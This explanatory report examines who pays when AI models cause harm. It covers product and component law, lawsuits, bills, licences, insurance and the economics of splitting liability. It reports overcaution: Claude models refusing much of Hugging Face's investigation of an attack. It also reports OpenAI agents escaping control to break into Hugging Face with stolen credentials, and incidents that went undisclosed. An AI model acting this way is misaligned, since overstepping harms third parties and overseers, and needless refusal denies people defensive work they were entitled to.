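It is unclear whether weights count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product. The court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different. Weights are more like software than a book, because a hospital runs them to do a job. A developer could still argue that uploading weights for free is like publishing a book.

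A developer that charges nothing for its model can still be liable, because the rule can reach goods that a business gives away to promote its sales. That could describe Alibaba's release of Qwen better than a university's release of Apertus. Fine-tuning is a bigger obstacle to a claim, because the traditional rule applies only if the product reaches its user without substantial change. The medical software company's fine-tuning would give the developer a strong argument that the model that injured the patient was not the one it released.

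The company that sold the finished summariser is a more promising defendant. If the hospital built the tool itself, the patient would usually have to rely on negligence, because most American courts treat hospitals as providers of services rather than sellers of the products they use in treatment. Logs matter in a product claim too, because without them the patient may be unable to show that the defect existed before the hospital changed anything.

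### The rule on component parts

A developer could also argue that it supplied only one part of the summariser. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts follow, describes two situations in which the maker of a component is liable:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in fitting the component into the finished product, and the way it was fitted made the product defective and caused the harm.

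Using a sound component badly does not make it defective, so the rule protects the developer if the hospital's 100-word limit caused the omission. The patient would have a better claim if the developer had accidentally published a corrupted file. A model's general tendency to drop passing remarks falls between these cases, because a court could see it as either a defect or a known limitation of language models.

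A developer that only uploads weights takes no part in building the summariser, so it has an unusually good defence under this rule. A developer whose engineers helped the medical software company design its product would be more likely to be held liable. If the model was fine-tuned after release, the developer can more easily argue that the component was sound when supplied, and missing logs make that argument harder to disprove.

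In the closest American case, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before he killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims against Character Technologies to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Google remained in the case partly because the mother alleged that it had helped build its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court reached a final decision. The allegations concerned close cooperation between two companies, which is very different from someone downloading a model anonymously.

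If several defendants are liable, what each one pays depends on how the state divides damages. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the $1 million to the hospital and 40% to the medical software company, which has only $100,000. If state law makes each defendant pay only its own share, the patient collects $700,000. If it lets the patient collect the whole sum from either defendant, the hospital also covers the company's $300,000 shortfall and pays $900,000.

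### Lawsuits over a developer's own agents

The best-known liability cases of 2026 concern developers of closed models. In one, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the attack.

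According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

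California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, the return of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts have often counted one violation per person misled, which could make the total enormous.

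OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and designed the test. In a self-hosted system, one organisation trains the model and another runs it. If a hospital downloaded Kimi K3 and its agent broke into a pharmacy's network, the hospital would have failed to contain the agent, and Moonshot would have had no way to monitor it. A ruling that OpenAI should have isolated its agents would therefore support a claim against the hospital more directly than one against Moonshot.

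Other parts of the California case could apply to developers that publish weights. If the state wins its claim about misleading safety statements, the same reasoning would apply to a developer that exaggerated the safety of a downloadable model. A court could also order such a developer to change how it tests future models.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in the year over harm to ChatGPT users. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state's attorney general also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product would help people harmed by finished chatbots. It would not settle whether a file of weights is a product, or whether its developer is liable after someone else retrains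 it.

### The debate in Washington

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than create new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider existing law more effective. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

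Liability law lets courts deal with harms that no regulator predicted, and it lets careful companies release products without anyone's permission. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to use, and few precedents show who pays when an agent causes damage. The developer of an open-weight model may also be abroad, unknown to the victim, or protected from liability because others modified the model. The deployer is therefore the easiest party to sue under existing law.

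Many members of Congress want to go further. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. User liability matters for open-weight models because a firm that hosts one itself is a user.

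The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant proposal for an injured patient. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It appears to be the legislation outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. As of early December it was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

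Such a law would still need a rule for modified models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a model statute in which anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version. If the SAFE AI Act used that definition, a patient might have a claim against the small medical software company but not against the laboratory that trained the original model.

Other bills would either expand or limit developers' liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, which would limit developers' liability when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers disclose their training data and evaluation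 methods. Many developers of open-weight models would have to disclose more about their data to benefit.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developers answer to third parties for unintended actions | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties can sue developers more easily | Proposed in October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Developers get protection in return for disclosure | Introduced in June 2025 |
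| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers get protection for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Sent to a state Senate committee in February 2026 |

The last row comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which would require a developer to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report to get the protection. A laboratory that releases open weights can easily publish both, even though it can't enforce the protocol on other people's copies.

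### State laws already passed

Several states have passed laws that affect developers or deployers. The table gives four that bear on the hospital's case.

| Law | Who it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Requires transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, with further duties for the largest companies |
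| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
| California AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used AI | Stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Health care providers, among others | Requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in care |

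The frontier laws in California and New York do not let an injured patient sue for compensation, and they concern much larger disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a July draft of a federal law, used the same figures. A summariser that endangers one patient a day would probably never meet these thresholds.

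These laws could still produce useful evidence, since a patient's lawyer could use a developer's published plan to show which risks the developer knew about and which tests it had promised to do. Another federal draft from June 2026 would require developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish important changes within 30 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these requirements closely follow existing state laws.

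AB 316 would affect the patient's case most directly. It covers the developer, the medical software company and the hospital, with no exception for free or modified models. None of them could avoid liability by saying the model acted on its own. They could still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

### Testing before release

A hospital that chooses an American closed model may be able to rely on some government testing, but it should not assume the same for an open-weight model. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that American open-weight models were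 exempt.

The exemption seems odd from a safety standpoint, because the government can ask a closed developer to correct a model later but cannot recall published weights. Officials apparently reconsidered. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. It is unclear whether it did, because CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration still had not published the framework.

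A deployer may therefore be the first outsider to test a new open-weight model. CAISI has tested several such models after release, but a hospital that installs one the week it comes out won't have those results. The tests also concern hacking, not whether a model omits a patient's allergies, so the hospital could not defend itself in court by saying it had relied on a federal review.

### What do licences and supplier contracts promise?

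Buyers of closed models often get an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if somebody makes a claim against them. People who download weights usually don't get one. The table compares two widely used open-weight licences with the standard business terms for closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and many Qwen models use the Apache licence.

| | Apache License 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License | Typical closed-model terms |
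|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | Little or no promise that output is accurate |
| Limits on use | None | Bans listed uses, including unlicensed medical practice, and requires a separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Supplier's usage policy |
| Claims by outsiders | No protection for the user | User must protect Meta against claims arising from the user's use | Supplier defends the customer against intellectual property claims |
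| Supplier's liability | Almost none | Almost none | Often no more than a year's fees |

The Llama indemnity protects Meta rather than the customer. If the injured patient sued Meta, the hospital might have to pay Meta's legal bill and any damages. The ban on unlicensed medical practice would not stop a licensed hospital from using the model. A hospital that broke another term could lose its right to use Llama, but the patient would gain nothing.

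Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that their services or output infringe intellectual property. This is valuable to a publisher or a software company, but it doesn't cover harm from a missing allergy. For that, the hospital would have to show that the supplier broke some other term of the contract.

Even then, the usual cap of one year's fees would leave the hospital with very little. At the average closed-model price of 2025, the summariser costs about $13,400 a year to run, so the cap would cover 1.3% of the patient's $1 million. For this kind of injury, the contract with a closed supplier protects the hospital much less than its reputation for accountability suggests. A large hospital group could negotiate a higher cap, but it would need to offer much more business than one summariser.

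Hosts can add promises that the developer did not make. The Apache licence expressly allows a company to sell a warranty or indemnity for the model, as long as it does so on its own behalf and protects the original contributors from any resulting claims. IBM, for example, offers intellectual property protection to customers who use its open-weight Granite models through its paid service. AWS limits its standard indemnity to a list of services, mainly Amazon's own models, so it may not cover every open model on Bedrock.

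A host that handles American patients' notes also has to sign a privacy agreement under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. This gives the hospital some protection if the host leaks the notes, but not if the model summarises them badly. The hospital's most useful contract may be with the medical software company, which can test the summariser for its intended use. However, an indemnity from that company is worth only as much as its assets and insurance can cover.

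### Why a licence cannot bind the patient

A licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever uses its files. The hospital accepts the "as is" terms when it downloads the model, but the patient never sees them and gets nothing in return for giving up a claim, so the developer cannot defeat the patient's lawsuit with the disclaimer alone. In product cases, American courts generally do not let sellers disclaim liability for personal injury, even to their own customers.

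The licence still affects who finally pays. Suppose the patient wins $1 million from Meta, with no finding against the hospital. Meta could ask the hospital to reimburse it under the Llama indemnity, although the hospital might argue that the clause doesn't cover Meta's own carelessness. A developer that released its model under the Apache licence would have no such indemnity. If the hospital paid the patient and then sued the developer, the disclaimer in either licence would be a strong defence, because the hospital did agree to it.

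The same rule applies to a closed supplier's liability cap, which can limit what the hospital recovers to $13,400 without limiting what the patient recovers from the supplier. For the patient, the advantage of a closed model is mainly practical, because a known company controlled the model, has records and can afford to pay.

### Insurance

For many hospitals, insurance matters more than any indemnity. Older policies often don't mention AI, so insurers and customers can disagree about whether they cover harm it causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional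 mistakes.

These exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. General liability policies for hospitals often exclude professional services, so the patient's claim would usually fall under the hospital's malpractice policy. The hospital should check whether that policy covers a doctor's reliance on software, a tool built by its own staff, and a model from an unknown developer. A small software company may be more exposed, because its general and professional liability policies may be the only money available to pay its indemnity.

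Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, for example, arranges policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with an audit of the customer's AI agents. An insurer pricing cover for a self-hosted model will probably want test results and logs, the same records the hospital would need in court. A hospital without them may find cover expensive or unavailable.

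### Where the loss ends up

If nobody was careless and the product claim fails, the patient bears whatever loss health or disability insurance doesn't cover, under every arrangement. The table shows a different case, in which the patient proves the hospital was careless and wins $1 million. The amounts for hosted models are based on a cap of one year's fees at the median hosted prices of November 2026.

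| Arrangement | Who probably pays first | Who else the patient could pursue | What the hospital could recover from its model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model as a service | Hospital and its insurer | Medical software company, and the developer on untested legal grounds | At most about $13,400, if the supplier broke the contract |
| Open-weight model bought from its developer | Hospital and its insurer | Medical software company, and the developer as the operator of the service | At most about $5,600, if the developer broke the contract |
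| Open-weight model bought from an independent host | Hospital and its insurer | Medical software company, the host if its changes caused the error, and the developer on weaker grounds | At most about $5,600 from the host, and nothing from the developer |
| Self-hosting | Hospital and its insurer | Medical software company, if one was involved, and the developer on weaker grounds | Nothing, and with Llama the hospital may also owe Meta's costs |

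## How should responsibility be divided?

When an AI summariser omits a patient's allergy, the hospital usually pays first, mainly because it is the easiest party to sue. That helps the patient, but the hospital may not be best placed to prevent the error. If the fault is in the released weights, the developer could protect many hospitals with one correction. A good rule would encourage everyone who can cheaply reduce the danger to do so, without making useful models too expensive to publish.

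### The cheapest way to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. Liability should therefore fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, since that party will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI and warns, based on later work by the economist Steven Shavell, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without liability is likely to spend too little on prevention.

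Suppose that 1,000 hospitals and clinics use the same open-weight model, and that its errors cause expected harm of $10,000 a year at each. The developer can halve the harm everywhere by spending $2 million a year on improving the model. Each deployer can also spend $2,000 a year monitoring its own copy, which halves whatever harm remains there.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
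|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's fix only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Monitoring only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Both | $4 million | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |

The total cost to society is lowest when the developer fixes the model and the deployers monitor it. If only the deployers are liable, the developer has no reason to pay for the fix. Each deployer still monitors, because spending $2,000 saves it $5,000 in damages, and the total cost is $7 million. If only the developer is liable, it fixes the model but the deployers don't monitor, and the total is again $7 million.

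The developer would then owe $5 million in damages on top of the $2 million for the fix. A closed developer could recover the $7 million by charging each deployer $7,000 more, but a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. If it expected to gain only $3 million from publishing the weights, it would not publish them, even if the deployers valued the model at far more than $7 million.

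### Why splitting the bill is not enough

Splitting the damages equally would still produce only one of the two precautions. Once the developer has fixed the model, monitoring prevents $2,500 of harm at each hospital. A hospital that pays half the damages would save only $1,250 by monitoring, which costs $2,000. If the hospitals already monitor, the fix would save the developer only $1.25 million and cost it $2 million. Both would act only if each bore at least 80% of the damages, which no split can achieve.

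A rule that depends on what each party did works better. Suppose the developer pays all the damages if it has not fixed the model, and the deployers pay if it has. The developer makes the fix, because $2 million is much less than it would otherwise owe. The deployers then bear the remaining harm, so they monitor, and the total cost falls to $6.5 million. The developer will publish the model if it expects to gain more than $2 million, so the developer that expected to gain $3 million would now publish it.

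To apply this rule, a court has to know what fix was available, what it cost and how much harm it would have prevented. The rule also depends on deployers installing the fix. If they all monitor but fewer than 80% install it, the fix prevents less than $2 million of harm and is no longer worth its cost. Very few of the Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues followed received security updates, so deployers of open weights would need a duty to install fixes as well as monitor.

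### Can the market do some of this?

Deployers that have to pay damages should be willing to pay more for a safer model, which gives a developer a reason to improve it even if nobody can sue the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this mathematically. One provider trains a model and negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms, which can then do further safety training of their own. The amount of useful safety data behind a firm's model is

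k + (n + 1)^ρ

where k is the number of examples the firm adds and n is the number the provider used. The exponent ρ reduces the value of the provider's examples, because they are less relevant to the firm's work. If ρ is 0.5, a million examples from the provider are worth about as much to each firm as a thousand of its own. The provider's examples help every firm, though. If examples cost everyone the same, it is cheaper for the provider to supply a million than for each firm to supply a thousand, as long as there are more than a thousand firms.

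Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. A legal safety minimum increases spending, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The theory concerns everyday errors rather than catastrophes, so it fits the missing allergy well. But Tsoy assumes the provider collects a fee. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers collects none, so it probably has even less reason to invest in safety.

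*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows how a rule aimed at one company can change what another does. It analyzes two firms that pay a closed developer to fine-tune its model and then compete for customers. Policies that push the firms to compete on price can backfire, because lower profit margins give them less reason to improve the product. These policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Policies that make the firms compete on quality always help consumers but reduce the firms' profits.

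That is a reason to make sellers of medical software publish error rates that hospitals can compare. But Qian and colleagues' model doesn't include liability or open weights, and its consumers choose what to buy, whereas a patient has no say in which summariser the hospital uses.

### Should deployers answer?

The deployer chooses the model, decides what it may do and benefits from the work it saves. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes Schneier as saying that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies". Businesses would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with software just to escape responsibility for mistakes. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would make deployers pay even if they had been careful. A company could not avoid this liability by switching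 to an open-weight model, because it would still be the deployer.

A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. According to Schneier, it rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A hospital that gives doctors a summary to save them from reading the notes would probably have little success arguing that they could have read the notes. But Google trained the model, ran it and published the answers, so the ruling is little help in dividing responsibility when separate companies do these things.

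Deployers often know too little to prevent the harm. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen. A small clinic can decide who checks its summaries, but it can't investigate how the developer trained the model. Testing can also be wasteful when every deployer repeats it. If 1,000 deployers each spent $50,000 looking for a fault that appears once in a thousand summaries, the total cost would be $50 million. The developer could look for the same fault once, though it would need realistic notes to test with.

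Deployers should pay for errors that come from their own instructions or lack of checks. It also makes sense to let a patient collect from the hospital first, without having to work out who trained what. But the hospital then needs a way to recover the developer's share, and most open-weight licences rule this out.

### Should developers answer?

Developers choose the training data and rewards, and they can correct a fault before it reaches anyone. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior says that AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers.

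Giving a model away does not make it safe. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares exempting open-source developers from liability to an old, now discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. A charity whose driver hits a pedestrian has to pay damages like anyone else. Atkinson (2025) would also hold open and closed developers to the same standards, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

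People who defend open release point out that a developer has no control over what others do with its files. Katie Steen-James, the Open Source Initiative's US policy manager, warns in All Things Open's *How to engage with policy makers when you're a developer* that state rules fail to distinguish developers from deployers, which could make contributors to an open project liable for uses they don't control. The Abundance Institute (2024), an American think tank, instead proposes punishing specific harmful uses after they happen, whether the model is open or closed. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas fears that different liability rules in each state would hurt small developers most. The law professor Gabriel Weil disputes Frazier's argument in *The case for AI liability* (2025).

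It would be a real loss if developers responded by keeping their weights private. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to use Claude models to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes how Hugging Face then turned to a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2.

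This is a strong argument against making developers pay for everything anyone does with their weights, but a weak one against making them pay for their own carelessness. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a defendant pays however careful it was. One of his reasons is that negligence takes better account of benefits to other people. This matters especially for open weights because the developer of a free model collects little of its value, so liability for all of the harm could stop a release that does much more good than damage. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it skipped a precaution it should have taken.

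*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) instead proposes stricter rules for closed developers, who would be responsible for every reported harm unless they could show that their model had not caused it. But a developer that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would be judged against a recognised standard. The proposal rewards disclosure but conflicts with privacy, because a supplier that had promised a hospital not to keep its prompts would have no records to use in its defence.

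### Should hosts carry duties?

Hosts are fewer than deployers and easier to find than many developers. They can keep logs, close abusive accounts and replace a faulty model for all their customers at once. Tse and colleagues add that a company running a model as a service can mark its output as AI-generated, while someone running the weights privately can omit or remove the mark.

In the example, large hosts have more reason to make the fix than small ones. If all the deployers monitor, a host that serves 900 of them and pays for their errors would save $2.25 million by making the fix, before counting its $2 million cost. Ten hosts with 100 customers each would save only $250,000 apiece, so none would make the fix alone. Hosts can make the fix only because the weights are open; with a closed model, everyone has to wait for the developer.

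In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would give hosts the heaviest responsibility. American law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro argues that advanced AI is similar because no safeguard can fully remove its risk to computer networks. Under this proposal, the host and the user of a model could each have to pay the victim in full. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what a careful AI company would have done.

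Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money. The comparison with dynamite is plausible for an agent that can break into networks, but not for a summariser whose errors a hospital can reduce with ordinary checks. His proposal makes the developer liable only if it is also the host or the user, so a developer that only publishes weights would have no new reason to make them safer.

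The bigger problem is that a deployer can avoid hosts by downloading the model. If duties made hosting much more expensive, some deployers would run models themselves, and the least experienced might leave their servers unprotected, like those that internet scans keep finding. Few organisations have the equipment to run the largest models, so duties on hosts work best for the most capable models and worst for small ones that, for example, a clinic can run on its own machine.

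Export controls have a similar limit. Anthropic could obey the June 2026 export order by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no developer can switch off weights already on thousands of private computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Obvious candidates are parties a government can still give orders to, such as a developer that has not yet published its weights, a chip supplier or a large host.

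Controls on publication itself would be much more damaging. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that they would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also bind only one country's developers. According to an article in Lawfare, a Chinese laboratory released open weights the day after the order to Anthropic.

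### Should responsibility follow control and knowledge?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, how much control it had and how able it was to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also look at the companies that supplied the AI.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) turns this idea into a more definite rule. Developers are responsible for a model's basic abilities, its tendencies and its known ways of failing. Deployers are responsible for the application they chose, who can use it, its safeguards and warnings, and any misleading promises. Suppose a chatbot doesn't react when someone asks about a school shooting, then about a particular school's layout and nearby gun shops. If the company that built the chatbot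 had stopped it from remembering earlier messages, responsibility would shift from the model's developer to that company.

In the hospital example, the developer would be responsible if the released weights tended to omit remarks made in passing and it knew or should have known this. The medical software company would be responsible for training examples that taught the model to leave out allergies, and the hospital would be responsible for setting a 100-word limit. This division gives each of them a reason to do the work it can do best.

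It also gives each of them a reason to blame the others. The patient would need experts to prove which change to the model caused the omission. If the experts cost $300,000 and the patient could recover only $200,000 in damages, the patient would probably never sue, and none of the parties would pay.

Courts can make this easier without deciding exactly what happened inside the model. Lior says they can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule, under which a jury could hear a case without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly performed less safely than people could legitimately expect. A summary that omits a recorded allergy might well qualify.

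The patient could then recover damages from the hospital, and the companies could dispute their shares among themselves. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) favour letting developers, intermediaries and users divide liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who have no contract with any of them. This could work if the hospital and a medical software company negotiate their contract. A standard open-weight licence is not negotiated, so the law would have to preserve the hospital's claim against a careless developer.

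### When the developer cannot pay

A developer with $1 million can't lose more than that, however much harm its model does. In the example, it would not spend $2 million on the fix to avoid damages it couldn't pay anyway. It might still publish the model if it expected to gain more than it could lose.

The same problem affects rich companies when the possible harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, also by Weil, observes that a company has no financial reason to care how much worse an accident could get once the accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay only $1 million.

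*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that three changes to the law would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's earlier *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses strict liability, compulsory insurance for companies that train or deploy advanced systems, and a safety fund financed by part of the punitive damages.

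His plan relies mainly on punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's loss. He explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that no company or insurer could pay for. Courts would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If the release above also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, punitive damages of $990 million for that accident would make up the missing $99 million of expected cost.

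American courts would resist such an award. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss, as a LawAI commentary acknowledges. If the smaller accident caused $10 million in damage, the punitive award would be 99 times that amount. The court would also need a good estimate of the chance of a disaster, which nobody has.

Ramakrishnan raises a more basic problem. Society depends on developers to investigate their models' dangers and disclose them, but fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to do neither. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance. This seems especially important for open weights, since a danger discovered after release may be impossible to remove.

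Compulsory insurance works better for ordinary injuries. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends it for certain uses of AI. An insurer could examine a medical software company's tests and refuse coverage if the company had been careless. But it would struggle to set a price for a developer that doesn't know whether ten hospitals use its weights or ten thousand. For open-weight models, it therefore makes more sense to require insurance from those who sell or use the finished product than from the developer.

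### When the developer is foreign or unknown

When a court can't reach a foreign developer, the law has to rely on the nearest party it can reach, such as a local host, the company that builds the weights into a product, or the deployer. That party can test the model, fine-tune it or choose another, though it can't change how the developer trained the model.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes treating Chinese models like any others and requiring safety tests for all of them. If Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for testing, an American host could pay for the tests before selling access. A small host might be unable to afford this and would have little reason to pay for results that its competitors could use for free.

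A government could do the tests instead, as CAISI already does for some models. It could also pay for a correction. In the example, if every deployer already monitored its copy, a government that spent $2 million on the correction would prevent $2.5 million of harm. The hospitals could split the cost at $2,000 each, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay. Open weights allow a government or the hospitals to correct the model without the original developer's cooperation.

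Sometimes the developer can't be identified, because a user has fine-tuned a model and uploaded it anonymously. A simple answer is to make whoever deploys such a model take on the developer's responsibility as well as their own. The medical software company would then have a good reason to choose a model with a known history and a developer it could contact. Fewer firms would use hobbyists' models, which would be unfair to some talented hobbyists, but leaving the patient with no one to sue would be worse.

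### When the deployer is a government

Lawsuits, which the White House may prefer to new safety rules, are a poor way to control the government's own use of AI because governments are immune from many claims unless they agree to be sued.

The US government has agreed to be sued in some cases. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, a patient at a veterans' hospital can usually seek damages for negligent treatment, so the hospital would have much the same reason to check its summaries as a private one. But the Act bars punitive damages, and in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled that it does not allow strict liability, even for dangerous activities. Weil's and Porcaro's main proposals would therefore not apply to federal agencies unless Congress changed the law.

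The Act also excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include an agency's choice of model. If a military agent running on an open-weight model misidentified a target, the victims would probably have no claim against the government. They would also struggle to sue the developer, since it might not know that the military had its model.

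State and local immunity varies, and many states limit how much a public hospital has to pay. Such a limit can remove the hospital's financial reason to take a precaution. If a hospital in the example paid for only a fifth of the harm it caused, monitoring would save it $1,000 a year but cost $2,000.

A legislature can waive the government's immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by AI, at least in ordinary services such as health care and benefits. Where it won't, as is likely for military and intelligence work, other institutions have to hold agencies accountable in place of the courts. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee could require test results before an agency uses a model, and reports of serious errors afterwards. These bodies need access to the agency's logs, because when a government runs its own copy of a model, no supplier has a record of what went wrong.
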